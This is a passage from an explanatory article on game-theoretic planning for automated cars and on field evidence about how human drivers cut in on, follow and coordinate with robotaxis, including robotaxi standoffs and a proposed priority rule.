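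When planning for one car, a program can check that each round reduces the car's cost. In a game, one car's cost may have to rise as the other's falls, so the program has no single number to check. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore can't guarantee that their method will settle on a solution, although it failed to in only six of 500 runs from random starting guesses. The result is an equilibrium of the last approximate game, which is not always an equilibrium of the original one. The method is fast, and solved a crossing with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second.

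This method only penalises closeness, so the cars may still get too close if keeping apart would incur a larger penalty. ALGAMES enforces the shared constraint by penalising violations and increasing the penalty after each round in which the planned paths still violate it. In 1,000 slightly different versions of a three-car merge, it found acceptable paths 99.5% of the time. It took 110 milliseconds on average, compared with 350 for the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues.

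### Why each order of passing is a separate solution

These programs look for local equilibria, in which no car can gain by making a small change to its path. At a merge, going ahead of the other car and going behind it are usually separate local equilibria. Gradually changing one plan into the other would at some stage put both cars at the merge point at the same time. A program that improves its plan in small steps can't get past the plans in which the cars collide, so it generally ends up with the order of passing closest to its starting guess.

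Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran the ALGAMES solver on a two-car merge from 20 random starting guesses, and every solution had one of two forms, which differed in which car went first. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway. Nearly all of the 500 starting guesses led to one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom.

*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) reports eight local equilibria for three players crossing an open area. In six of them, the players pass through the middle one at a time, in a different order in each. In the other two, they all circle the middle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Every player did better by circling than by taking turns, but a program could still settle on taking turns if it started from a poor initial guess.

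A shared constraint can also allow infinitely many equilibria for the same order or side. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a wide, unmarked road and their centres must pass at least 2 metres apart. Both keep left, and each car's cost is the square of how far it moves sideways. If one moves 0.5 metres, the other's best response is to move 1.5 metres, because moving less would cause a collision and moving more would raise its cost. Every other way of dividing the 2 metres is also an equilibrium. Keeping right gives another continuous set of equilibria, separated from the first by combinations of moves that would cause a collision.

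ALGAMES narrows down the equilibria by applying the same penalty to both cars for violating the constraint. In the example, each car then moves 1 metre. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe this as a kind of fairness, but the split depends on the units of the two cost functions. Multiplying the first car's cost function by ten makes that car move only 0.18 metres and the other 1.82, even though neither car's preferences among its own paths have changed.

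A local equilibrium can also be a poor plan. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slower one on a narrow road. Staying behind is a local equilibrium because small changes to the car's path don't help. Overtaking would be better, but a program that tries only small changes never finds that plan.

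### When two cars calculate different equilibria

If two merging cars find different valid equilibria, both may go or both may yield, as happened when Geary and colleagues' simulated cars disagreed about which was leading.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested this by giving two simulated cars very different starting guesses. The cars' initial plans were incompatible in a third of 100 merges, but after the cars had replanned for a while, only two mismatches remained, in which each car kept to its original plan. In another run, each car at first planned to let the other go ahead, but they agreed on an order within 0.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that a mismatch can end when one order becomes impossible, for example because a car would have to brake harder than it can.

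Engle and colleagues had much worse results. When their simulated cars followed paths from different equilibria without replanning, they collided in most cases. When each car instead replanned at every step, choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself, the cars still collided in almost all the scenarios. Replanning renewed the conflict because each car chose in its own favour every time. Le Cleac'h and colleagues' cars had disagreed because of their starting guesses, and neither car had a reason to keep to the order it had planned.

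Engle and colleagues suggest that similar mismatches may explain accidents in which one driver misjudges another's path or speed. A 2013 US report attributed at least 13% of accidents to such errors. But that category also includes drivers who misjudged a distance, with no disagreement about who should go first.

### Potential games

Some games, called potential games, are easier to solve because a single function tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player alone changes their action, this function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The merge game has such a function, which we can set to 0 when both drivers yield.

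| | Through driver goes | Through driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | −94 | 4 |
| **Merging driver yields** | 4 | 0 |

If both drivers are yielding and one goes instead, that driver gains 4 seconds, so the potential rises to 4. If the other driver then goes too, that driver's payoff falls by 98, from −2 to −100, so the potential falls to −94. The two pure equilibria are the peaks of the potential, because at each of them neither driver can raise it by acting alone.

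The potential differs from the drivers' total payoff. When one driver ends a double yield by going, that driver gains 4 seconds and the other gains 2, so the total payoff rises from −8 to −2. The potential rises by only 4 because it leaves out the other driver's gain.

The potential and the total payoff can move in opposite directions. Suppose pushing ahead in a queue saves a driver 1 second but delays the other driver by 3. If both push ahead, each loses 2 seconds overall. The potential is 0 if neither pushes ahead, 1 if one does and 2 if both do, while the total payoff falls from 0 to −2 and then −4. A program that maximised the potential would therefore choose the outcome that is worst for the two drivers together.

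A trajectory game has a potential if each car's cost is the sum of a private part, which depends only on its own path, and a shared part that is the same for both cars, such as a penalty for closeness. The potential is the sum of the private parts plus the shared part counted once. Because the players are minimising costs, an equilibrium is a low point of the potential instead of a peak. Rabbani and colleagues' one-step example has this form, and the equilibrium speeds of 1/3 minimise the potential. Total cost counts the shared part twice and is lowest when both players move at 0.3. Each player's cost would then be 0.300 instead of 0.306, but neither would choose that speed on its own.

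This structure lets a program solve one optimisation problem instead of several linked ones, but Rabbani and colleagues point out that it is restrictive. Multiplying the merging driver's payoffs by ten leaves the drivers' best responses unchanged, but a single function can then no longer match both drivers' gains exactly. Weighted versions can handle this rescaling, but not every conflict between drivers.

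*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drivers whose intentions are unknown. It treats each driver's possible intentions, such as turning left or going straight, as separate players. Each player chooses the path with the lowest average cost, weighted by how likely the other drivers' intentions are. The paper shows that the resulting game is also a potential game under further assumptions, including that everyone agrees on these probabilities.

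A potential makes equilibria easier to find but doesn't always show which one to choose. In the merge game, the potential peaks at 4 in both equilibria. If the through driver is in the loaded van from earlier, the peak where the van goes first rises to 5, so the higher peak is also the risk-dominant order. A program that only climbs to the nearest peak may still stop at the lower one.

### Inferring which equilibrium the other car is following

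Peters and colleagues propose that a robot should work out which equilibrium people are already following and then join them. Their program solves the game from many random starting guesses to get a set of possible equilibria. Every 0.1 seconds, it compares people's positions with those predicted by each equilibrium. It gives more weight to the equilibria with accurate predictions, and the robot plays its part in the one with the most weight. This is a form of particle filtering, a standard way to track something a program can't observe directly.

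At a merge, for example, the through car may speed up in one equilibrium and brake in the other. Suppose the two predicted speeds differ by 0.3 metres per second after each step, and the car's actual speed always matches the first prediction. If the errors have a variance of 0.1, as in Peters and colleagues' model, each observation multiplies the odds for the first equilibrium by *e*^(0.3²/0.2), or about 1.57. A program that starts from even odds would assign the first equilibrium a probability of about 90% after five observations, which take half a second.

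Peters and colleagues compared this program with one that kept to a randomly chosen equilibrium, in 100 simulations with three players. Inference made the robot's predictions more accurate, especially for the middle of the encounter, and reduced all three players' costs, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. With five players, the robot benefited even more, because a random guess was less likely to match what the others were doing. But each update then took 3.2 seconds on average, too long for a program meant to replan every 0.1 seconds.

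The method can find only the equilibria that its starting guesses lead to. It also assumes that the people have already agreed with each other, perhaps through cues that a robot can't read. That is a strong assumption at a merge with one other driver, who may still be waiting to see what the automated car does.

### Choosing an equilibrium by a shared objective

Engle and colleagues instead rank the equilibria by an overall objective. Their method, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, represents each car's possible movements as a network of one-second manoeuvres. An outer search builds joint plans for all the cars, always extending the most promising one first. An inner search then checks whether any car could do better by deviating while the others kept to the plan. If so, the program discards the plan and all its extensions.

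The method can safely discard the longer plans because, if a car could reach the same place at the same time with a lower penalty during the first three seconds, it could make the same improvement in any plan that began with those three seconds. The method therefore doesn't depend on a starting guess and can compare overtaking with staying behind.

However, the inner search considers only alternatives that end in the same place after the same number of steps. The usual definition of an equilibrium is stricter because it also includes alternatives in which a car gets further in the same time. A plan in which both cars wait unnecessarily could therefore pass the inner search, and the overall objective would have to rule it out.

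For two cars, the overall objective is *αJ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*J*₂, where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the cars' costs and *α* is the priority of car 1. If car 1 is the merging car in the merge game, the objective is 2(1 − *α*) when it goes first and 2*α* when it goes second, so it should go first when *α* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two orders tie. Engle and colleagues' program behaved similarly at a simulated crossroads. Car 1 went first if *α* was 0.5 or more and car 2 went first otherwise, so the numbering of the cars in effect decided the order when their priorities were equal.

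In a three-lane merge, lowering the merging car's priority and raising the penalty for closeness changed its plan from squeezing between the other cars to waiting for them. A traffic authority could set these weights to reflect right of way. But the objective adds up different cars' costs, so it has the same problem with units as other measures of total welfare.

The method is also slow for a moving car. Two-car problems on a two-lane road took between 0.03 and 4.6 seconds to solve. On a racetrack, adding a third car increased the time for one problem from 0.25 to 526 seconds. These times don't include building the network of manoeuvres, which took several hours for one scenario.

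### Keeping both orders open

Qi and colleagues, whose example of two cars in a narrow corridor appeared earlier, avoid choosing an equilibrium in advance. Their opinion-guided strategy keeps every acceptable combination of actions available until the cars' behaviour settles the matter. Each car has an "opinion", a number *z* that is positive if the car leans towards going first and negative if it leans towards yielding. Car *i*'s opinion changes at the rate

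*ż*ᵢ = −*dz*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ tanh(*νz*ᵢ + *βΓ*ᵢ*z*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ).

The first term pulls the opinion back towards neutral at a rate set by *d*. The tanh function keeps the opposing push between −1 and 1, and *ρ*, which the researchers call attention, sets its strength. Inside the brackets, *ν* makes a car's opinion reinforce itself, *β* sets how much the other car's opinion *z*ⱼ matters, and *b* is any initial preference. At a merge, *Γ* is −1, so a car leans towards yielding when the other leans towards going.

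To see how two identical cars can take different roles, suppose neither has an initial preference and both *ν* and *β* equal *κ*. If *D* is the difference between the two opinions, then *D* changes at the rate −*dD* + 2*ρ* tanh(*κD*), which is approximately (2*ρκ* − *d*)*D* when *D* is small. A small difference therefore grows if *ρ* is greater than *d*/(2*κ*) and shrinks if *ρ* is smaller. The sum of the opinions shrinks towards zero in both cases, so if the difference grows, the cars end up with opposite opinions.

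In Qi and colleagues' example, *d*, *ρ* and *κ* are all 3, so the attention is well above the threshold of 0.5. If we measure time in seconds, a difference of 0.001 between the opinions grows to 0.1 in about 0.3 seconds. The opinions then settle near 1 and −1. If they started exactly equal, they would stay equal, because the mechanism can only amplify an existing difference, but real cars would almost always differ slightly in position, timing or sensor readings.

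The cars don't need to send each other their opinions. At a merge, for example, the program estimates the other car's opinion from whether that car's speed is in the upper or lower half of the possible range.

Qi and colleagues prove that this strategy always leads two cars to an acceptable combination of actions, under these conditions:

- Both cars know which combinations are acceptable, sort their actions into the same groups (such as fast and slow), and use the same rule for responding to each other's opinions.
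- Whichever group the other car chooses from, the car has a response that works with every rational action in that group.
- The attention is above the threshold.
- The opinions settle before the cars act, and the situation doesn't change in the meantime.
- The other car is rational, which here means that each of its actions belongs to at least one acceptable combination.

Without communication, the car's estimate of the other's opinion must also be accurate enough. The definition of rationality is broad enough that, in the merge game, a car that always goes and a car that always yields both count as rational, because each action belongs to one of the pure equilibria.

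The researchers tested the strategy in three simulated case studies. In the first, a car merged safely from a slip road in all 200 runs. The other cars kept a random fixed speed in 100 runs, and used the same strategy with a random initial preference in the other 100. In the second, two robot arms had to sort cubes on a shared table without blocking each other. They succeeded in all 20 trials with the opinion-guided strategy, compared with 11 when one arm always had priority and 3 when the arms did not respond to each other's opinions.

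The third case study used the narrow corridor. Each car lost 1 point per step, gained 20 for reaching its goal and lost 100 for a collision. The researchers calculated every pure equilibrium at each position and used the opinions to choose among them. They compared four kinds of program: one that always followed equilibrium A, one that always followed equilibrium B, one that gave priority to the car closer to the conflict area, and one that used the opinion-guided strategy. The table shows how often each pairing succeeded in 100 runs.

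| Car 1 | Car 2: always A | Car 2: always B | Car 2: closer car first | Car 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Closer car first | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinion-guided | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The priority rule failed in about a quarter of runs even when both cars used it. When the cars were almost equally close, noise and delay could give them different answers about which was closer. The opinion-guided cars could recover from such an error because their opinions kept changing in response to each other.

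In a larger simulation, ten opinion-guided cars all reached their goals without a collision or standoff, but the researchers assumed that each car would meet only one other at a time. Their guarantee covers two cars with two options, so it doesn't apply to four cars that arrive at a crossroads together.

### Copies, other programs and people

The three approaches make different assumptions about the other car.

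| Approach | What the program must know | How the other car must behave |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The others' goals and costs | Roughly follow one of the equilibria the program has found |
| Shared objective | Every car's goal and cost, and how to weigh them | Follow the equilibrium that the same objective selects |
| Opinion-guided | Which combinations of actions are acceptable | Always choose an action that fits one of them |

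The inference method is designed for situations where others lead, so two cars that both use it have a problem when they meet. Peters and colleagues did not test two robots that were both trying to follow. If each took the other's slowing down as yielding, both might speed up, and then both might slow down again. Randomness in their starting guesses could break the tie, but the method does not guarantee this.

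A shared objective requires the cars to give the same weight to each car's costs, which identical software does not guarantee. Two copies that each put their own passengers first have different objectives, and Engle and colleagues produced most of their collisions this way. Of the three strategies, only the opinion-guided one has been shown in tests to be able to settle which copy goes first, so it is the most relevant to the reported standoffs between robotaxis from the same company.

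There is limited evidence on how these programs perform when they meet a different program. In Peters and colleagues' tests, the other players used the same model of the game as the robot and differed only in which equilibrium they followed. Qi and colleagues' programs differed more in how they chose, but the corridor test assumed that each program had the other car's goal and that both used the same definition of an acceptable action. A car from another manufacturer might use a different minimum safe gap, so its program could classify an action as dangerous that the first program classifies as acceptable.

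None of the three papers tested its method of choosing an equilibrium with people. However, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran their solver on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it. When one person unexpectedly turned sharply to the right, the robot replanned and kept its distance. The test shows that the calculation is fast enough to use around people, but it doesn't show that the robot and the people had settled on the same equilibrium.

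Human drivers' goals are also harder to identify than those of simulated players. A driver may slow down to look for a turning, and a program that models the driver as going straight on could misclassify this as yielding. Rabbani and colleagues suggest learning the other player's best responses from past encounters, which removes the need to specify that player's goals. They tested this in a simulated two-car race, where the other driver's aim is much clearer than in ordinary traffic.

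People could also take advantage of a car that adapts to their behavior. In the corridor test, cars with a fixed plan got the order they wanted every time they met an opinion-guided car. Qi and colleagues counted these runs as successes because both cars got through. But a person who noticed that only the opinion-guided car adapted would have a reason to commit early to going first, as they would with a car that always yields.

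## What robotaxis in service show

The theory predicts that in ordinary traffic, people will take advantage of automated cars that reliably yield, and that automated cars will get stuck if they don't share a convention with the drivers around them. Robotaxis are a more realistic test of this than a simulator, because the people they meet are trying to get somewhere, can be hurt and have not volunteered for a study. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is harder to tell why people behave as they do. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project.

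### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo car

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured how much room drivers left when they cut in front of Waymo cars and human-driven cars. They used 25,906 nine-second recordings from a public collection, in which a Waymo car's sensors track the vehicles around it. Their program found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. They measured the gap from the entering car's rear bumper to the front bumper of the car behind when the entering car crossed into the lane.

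| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage of the entering car | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference between the median gaps is much too large to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. If we pick one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo car is smaller about 57% of the time.

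Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will yield, or they may unconsciously leave less room because the car brakes so reliably. In support of the first, they say that drivers approached the Waymo car at higher closing speeds. This misreads the data, because the speed difference is the entering car's speed minus the speed of the car behind, so a positive figure means that the entering car is pulling away. The Waymo car was closing on the entering car in only 61 of the 706 cases (8.6%).

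A small gap is much less dangerous when it is growing. At the median speed differences, the gap ahead of a Waymo car grows by 1.9 metres per second and the gap ahead of a human-driven car by 1.1. Starting from their median sizes, the two gaps would be equal after about 2.3 seconds. Many of the drivers who pulled in ahead of a Waymo car may simply have been overtaking it while it kept to the speed limit.

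The cut-in that the paper replays as a typical example was unlike most of the 706. The Waymo car was already catching up at 3 metres per second when the other car cut in, and the other driver then braked until the two cars were 1.1 seconds from a collision.

However, the difference looks larger when the gaps are measured in time. Subtracting the median speed advantage from the median entering speed puts the Waymo car at about 45 kilometres per hour. At that speed, it covers the 7.58-metre gap in 0.6 seconds. The same calculation for human-driven cars gives 1.0 seconds, so entering drivers left the Waymo car less time to react if they had to brake suddenly. The researchers also compared cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour, and the median gaps were still 7.51 metres for the Waymo car and 9.25 metres for human-driven cars. The Waymo car's own speed is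 therefore an unlikely explanation, but this comparison doesn't control for how fast the entering cars were pulling away.

Cut-ins with gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo car than ahead of human-driven cars. This doesn't fit the exploitation argument well, since if drivers believed that a Waymo car would always make room, the boldest should have squeezed into tight gaps more often. But this isn't decisive either, because more of the cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars happened in slow traffic, where a 5-metre gap is normal.

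The recordings also show only the gaps that drivers accepted. Researchers would need the rejected gaps too, to tell whether drivers accept gaps in front of automated cars that they would refuse in front of human-driven ones. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that a Waymo car leaves more space in front of it than most people do, which may be why drivers can cut in. Counting cut-ins doesn't answer the question either, because each recording has one Waymo car and often many human-driven ones.

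Some of the measurements are also doubtful. The paper gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance between the Waymo car and the entering car during the lane change. That is impossible if the median gap at the moment of entry was 7.58 metres, unless the researchers measured one distance between the cars' bumpers and the other between their centres. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds, barely more than the program's 0.5-second minimum, so the program may have counted some movements that were not full lane changes.

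The data also comes from a collection that Waymo researchers described in 2021, when few drivers had much experience of robotaxis. The paper assumes that the public already knew how such cars behave, but most drivers at that time probably didn't. If people learn to exploit automated cars by meeting them often, these recordings would miss most of the effect.

Whatever their motives, the drivers delayed the Waymo car only slightly. Its speed typically fell by 2.4 kilometres per hour in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 for human-driven cars. If it stayed that much slower for ten seconds, it would lose about 7 metres, or half a second. A driver who yields in the merge game loses four times as much.

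### A car that only looked automated

If drivers exploit automated cars because of what they believe about them, they should also exploit a car convincingly disguised as one. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, report a test of this for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. In 2019 they drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland motorways, making 16 trips with the car looking normal and 32 with "self-driving" written on its sides and a pod of equipment on its roof. An illuminated sign at the back read "Automation ON" on half of the disguised trips and "Automation OFF" on the other half.

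Drivers noticed the disguise. Of those passing, 30% looked at the disguised car for more than two seconds, compared with about 3% for the ordinary-looking one. They also took longer to pass the disguised car, averaging 5.5 to 6 seconds instead of about 4.5. Of the drivers in the adjacent lane, 4.8% moved a lane further away from the disguised car as they passed, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary one.

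But they did not take advantage of it in any way the researchers could detect. A car counted as cutting in if it entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead, and as tailgating if it stayed less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds. Neither was significantly more common with the disguise. Drivers were less likely to tailgate when the sign said automation was on than when it said automation was off. This comparison is useful because the car looked equally odd in both cases.

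The test could have missed a modest effect. Only 168 of the 1,300 vehicles that entered the lane (13%) cut in by this definition. If the vehicles were spread evenly across the conditions, a rise to 16% would probably not have reached statistical significance. The Cadillac also spent most of its time in the slowest lane, where fewer drivers have a reason to cut in.

More importantly, no company was testing automated cars on public roads in the area at the time, so Maryland drivers could not have learned from experience that such cars yield. Many apparently stared at this one or avoided it. In the Dutch field test, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, people did accept smaller gaps in front of a supposedly automated car, but they knew they were in a study and some had heard good things about how the car behaved. A label may therefore encourage people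 to push in only once they have some reason to expect the car to give way.

### Why people follow automated cars more closely

Drivers following an automated car can also take advantage of it. Chu and colleagues (2026) conclude, in *Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios*, that automated cars drive more safely but lead people to take more risks. Earlier studies had often found that people keep a shorter time headway behind an automated car, meaning they reach the same point on the road sooner after it.

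A shorter headway behind an automated car can have causes other than a change in the driver's attitude. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined three other explanations, using recordings made by automated cars of the ride-hailing company Lyft. One is that the recordings show drivers following automated cars in different situations from drivers following human-driven cars. If an automated car spends more of its recorded time cruising, for example, while the human-driven cars are often pulling away from traffic lights, the average headways will differ even if drivers don't care what kind of car is in front.

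The other two explanations concern how the car in front drives. Automated cars may vary less from one another and from moment to moment, and they may also have a different typical style. Suppose a driver never wants to be less than 1 second behind. If the car in front keeps changing speed, so that the headway swings by half a second either way, the driver has to aim for 1.5 seconds. If a steadier car reduces the swing to 0.2 seconds, the driver can aim for 1.2 seconds, following more closely without being more reckless. Jiao and colleagues found that all three explanations contributed to the shorter headways.

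Two other papers give reasons for caution about such comparisons. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) points out that recordings of automated cars at different speeds often come from different kinds of road, so an apparent effect of automation may partly be an effect of the road. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, distinguishes drivers who change how they follow from drivers who follow as before but behind different vehicles. The average headway can therefore change even when drivers' behaviour does not.

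Experiments can separate the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of its driving. In a road test reported in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how people followed an automated car and a human-driven one when they couldn't tell which was which. They concluded that people respond to their own trust in the technology and not to how the car drives. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow automated cars closely because those cars are steady, since steadiness should have the same effect whether or not people know the car is automated. However, the driver of the human-driven car may have driven more smoothly than people usually do because it was a test.

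*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which the car in front looked either automated or ordinary, and drove either like an automated car or like a person. This design can show whether drivers respond to how the car looks or how it drives. Alhuraish and colleagues report that in the Dutch field test, where the researchers also controlled the conditions, people followed the supposedly automated car more closely. So some of the effect is probably real, and the recordings exaggerate it.

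Any change in how people drive around automated cars may also be limited to some drivers. According to *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a higher share of automated cars had no significant effect on defensive drivers but may lead some other types to drive more aggressively. A small change in the average headway could therefore hide a large change among the minority of drivers who pose the most risk to an automated car.

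Following distances are also weak evidence of who yields to whom. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) points out that research on how people adapt to automated cars has mainly studied one car following another and neglected the more complicated encounters at urban junctions, where drivers must work out who goes first.

### Do closer gaps lead to more crashes?

If people cut in on robotaxis and follow them too closely, we might expect more rear-end collisions. Fortune (2015) reported on an early University of Michigan study in which self-driving cars were rear-ended 50% more often than ordinary vehicles. But so few self-driving cars were on the road then that a handful of collisions could produce such a figure.

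More recent data show the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

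These figures help explain why robotaxis have a reputation for being rear-ended. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had a smaller reduction in being rear-ended than in other kinds of crash, so being rear-ended makes up nearly twice as large a share of their crashes. If human drivers are the one in front and the one behind about equally often, since a rear-end collision between two of them involves one of each, then a Waymo car in a rear-end collision is the one in front about 87% of the time. Anyone who looks only at a list of robotaxi crashes will see many cars hit from behind, even though robotaxis are rear-ended less often per mile than human drivers.

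The 91% figure is more relevant to cut-ins, because a car that cuts in too close risks being hit by the car behind. Waymo's cars evidently avoid most of these collisions, but this doesn't show that people treat them considerately. Pushing in front of a car that always yields delays it without causing a crash, and Teoh and colleagues did not measure delays.

The crash rates also don't show that people keep a safe distance. If people followed a Waymo car more closely than they would follow a human driver, but it braked hard much less often, it could be rear-ended less often even though each hard stop would be more dangerous. The crash rate reflects only the combined effect of how the Waymo car drives and how the people behind it drive.

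The comparison required some judgement because companies must report even trivial incidents involving automated cars to the federal government, whereas the figures for human drivers come from police reports. The researchers read the descriptions of driverless incidents and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Real people often don't report crashes that they should, so this method may well understate Waymo's advantage. But the companies supplied the descriptions, and the results apply only to the Waymo cars in the study, not to robotaxis in general.

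### From waiting at a stop sign to pushing in

The second prediction, that cars without a shared convention get stuck, has a well-known early example. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google car couldn't get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. It waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward.

The Google car followed the written rule, while the other drivers followed the local practice of claiming a turn by creeping ahead. Those drivers had no trouble coordinating with each other. Only the Google car was stuck, and it would have kept waiting as long as other drivers kept arriving. The episode is closer to the case of the visitor who relies on a stop sign in a town where nobody obeys it than to that of two drivers who are each waiting for the other.

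Google had fixed the problem well before the story became famous. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2011 that when other drivers did not let Google's car take its turn, the car moved forward a little to show that it was about to go. The engineer Chris Urmson said the car could not drive in the real world without such behaviour. Creeping forward also lets the car detect how other drivers respond, as in Sadigh and colleagues' experiments.

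In 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle and The Wall Street Journal described Waymo's cars as driving noticeably more assertively than they used to. The company's managers gave two main reasons. Very passive cars held up traffic, especially on busy streets, and people can more easily predict a car that behaves as they expect a driver to.

Both reasons fit the view that driving is a coordination problem. A car that hesitates when everyone expects it to go causes a double yield, and participants in Scarì and colleagues' study spent longer watching a car that was hard to read. Waymo's explanation depends only on excessive politeness being confusing, not on people taking advantage of its cars.

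Assertiveness should also make drivers less tempted to exploit the car, because they can no longer be sure that it will give way. It is unknown whether this has happened, since a company's reasons for the change are evidence of what it intended but don't show how other drivers responded. Researchers could find out by applying the same definition of a cut-in to recordings from the same streets before and after the change. The 2021 collection would provide only the recordings from before.

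### When robotaxis block each other

When a robotaxi gives way to people, most of them will probably move, but two robotaxis running the same software may each keep waiting for the other, as in the reports that Qi and colleagues cite.

A group of stopped robotaxis is a coordination failure only if the cars are able to drive and could all get through in some order, but each is waiting for another or blocking it. A car that has lost its connection or can't recognise a traffic light would stay stopped even if the other cars gave way.

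San Francisco has had several robotaxi stoppages that an agreement about who goes first would not have resolved. In June 2022, a group of driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival there, blocked a street for about two hours. Wired reported that the cars had lost contact with a company server.

In December 2025, a power cut switched off many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see. So many cars asked at once that the answers were delayed, which by Waymo's account was the main cause of the problem. Coordination was probably also part of the difficulty, because cars and people had to settle who went first without a signal.

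A case from August 2024 is closer to a coordination problem. Residents near a San Francisco car park complained that Waymo cars were honking at each other in the middle of the night. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle came too close at low speed, which can warn a human driver who is reversing. Such a signal can be useless between identical cars, and in a car park full of them manoeuvring around each other, there was no human driver to warn. Waymo changed the software.

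Robotaxis from different companies can also get into standoffs, as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla cars did in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. Identical software can't explain that standoff. Programs from different companies may differ in how they decide who has priority, how much space they require to pass, or how they interpret a small movement by another car. Any of these differences could leave all the cars waiting, as could a fault in one car that blocked the others.

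Video of a standoff can't distinguish these possibilities, because a car that is yielding looks the same as one that has broken down. The companies' records could, if they included each program's predictions of what the other cars would do. Each company's records would cover only its own car, so the companies would need to compare them.

Encounters between robotaxis from different companies have probably been much rarer than encounters between copies of the same system. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that by late May, Waymo had registered 577 automated vehicles in Texas and Tesla had registered 42. If all these cars drove in one city and met at random, two Waymo cars would meet about seven times as often as a Waymo and a Tesla. The real ratio in Austin could be different, since the figures cover the whole state and leave out Zoox.

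Given these numbers, anecdotes are also weak evidence of how common standoffs are. People film stuck cars, not the thousands of times that two robotaxis pass each other unnoticed. Calculating the rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of failures, and only the companies can count both. Human drivers get into standoffs too, but these usually end with a wave or some reversing and never reach the news.

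### A rule for cars that can talk

Two copies of one program don't need a sophisticated solution. Each car could wait for a random time of up to 4 seconds, then move, but stop again if it sees the other moving. If a car takes half a second to notice, the two get in each other's way only when their waiting times are less than half a second apart. That happens 23% of the time, and three times in a row about 1.3% of the time. The opinion-guided strategy is a more refined way to turn a small difference between the cars into opposite roles.

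Cars that can exchange messages could do better still. Each could send a random number, and the car with the higher number would go first. This would work like a traffic light that appears only when two cars need it, and each company's cars would have priority half the time. It would not help if the road was blocked or one of the cars had broken down.

Some of the groundwork for cooperation between automated vehicles already exists. The standards body SAE International has published J3216, which classifies cooperation by whether cars share their position, share their intentions, seek agreement on a plan, or follow instructions from outside. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for direct radio communication between vehicles in part of the 5.9 GHz band. But neither the classification nor the radio rules oblige rival companies to agree on how their cars decide who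 goes first.

A company can solve the problem within its own fleet by updating its software, but solving it between fleets requires rivals to adopt the same rule. Each would gain from a common rule, but they could face a coordination problem of their own in choosing one. A company whose cars usually arrive at junctions first might prefer to give priority to the first arrival, while one whose cars carry passengers more often might prefer to give it to occupied cars.
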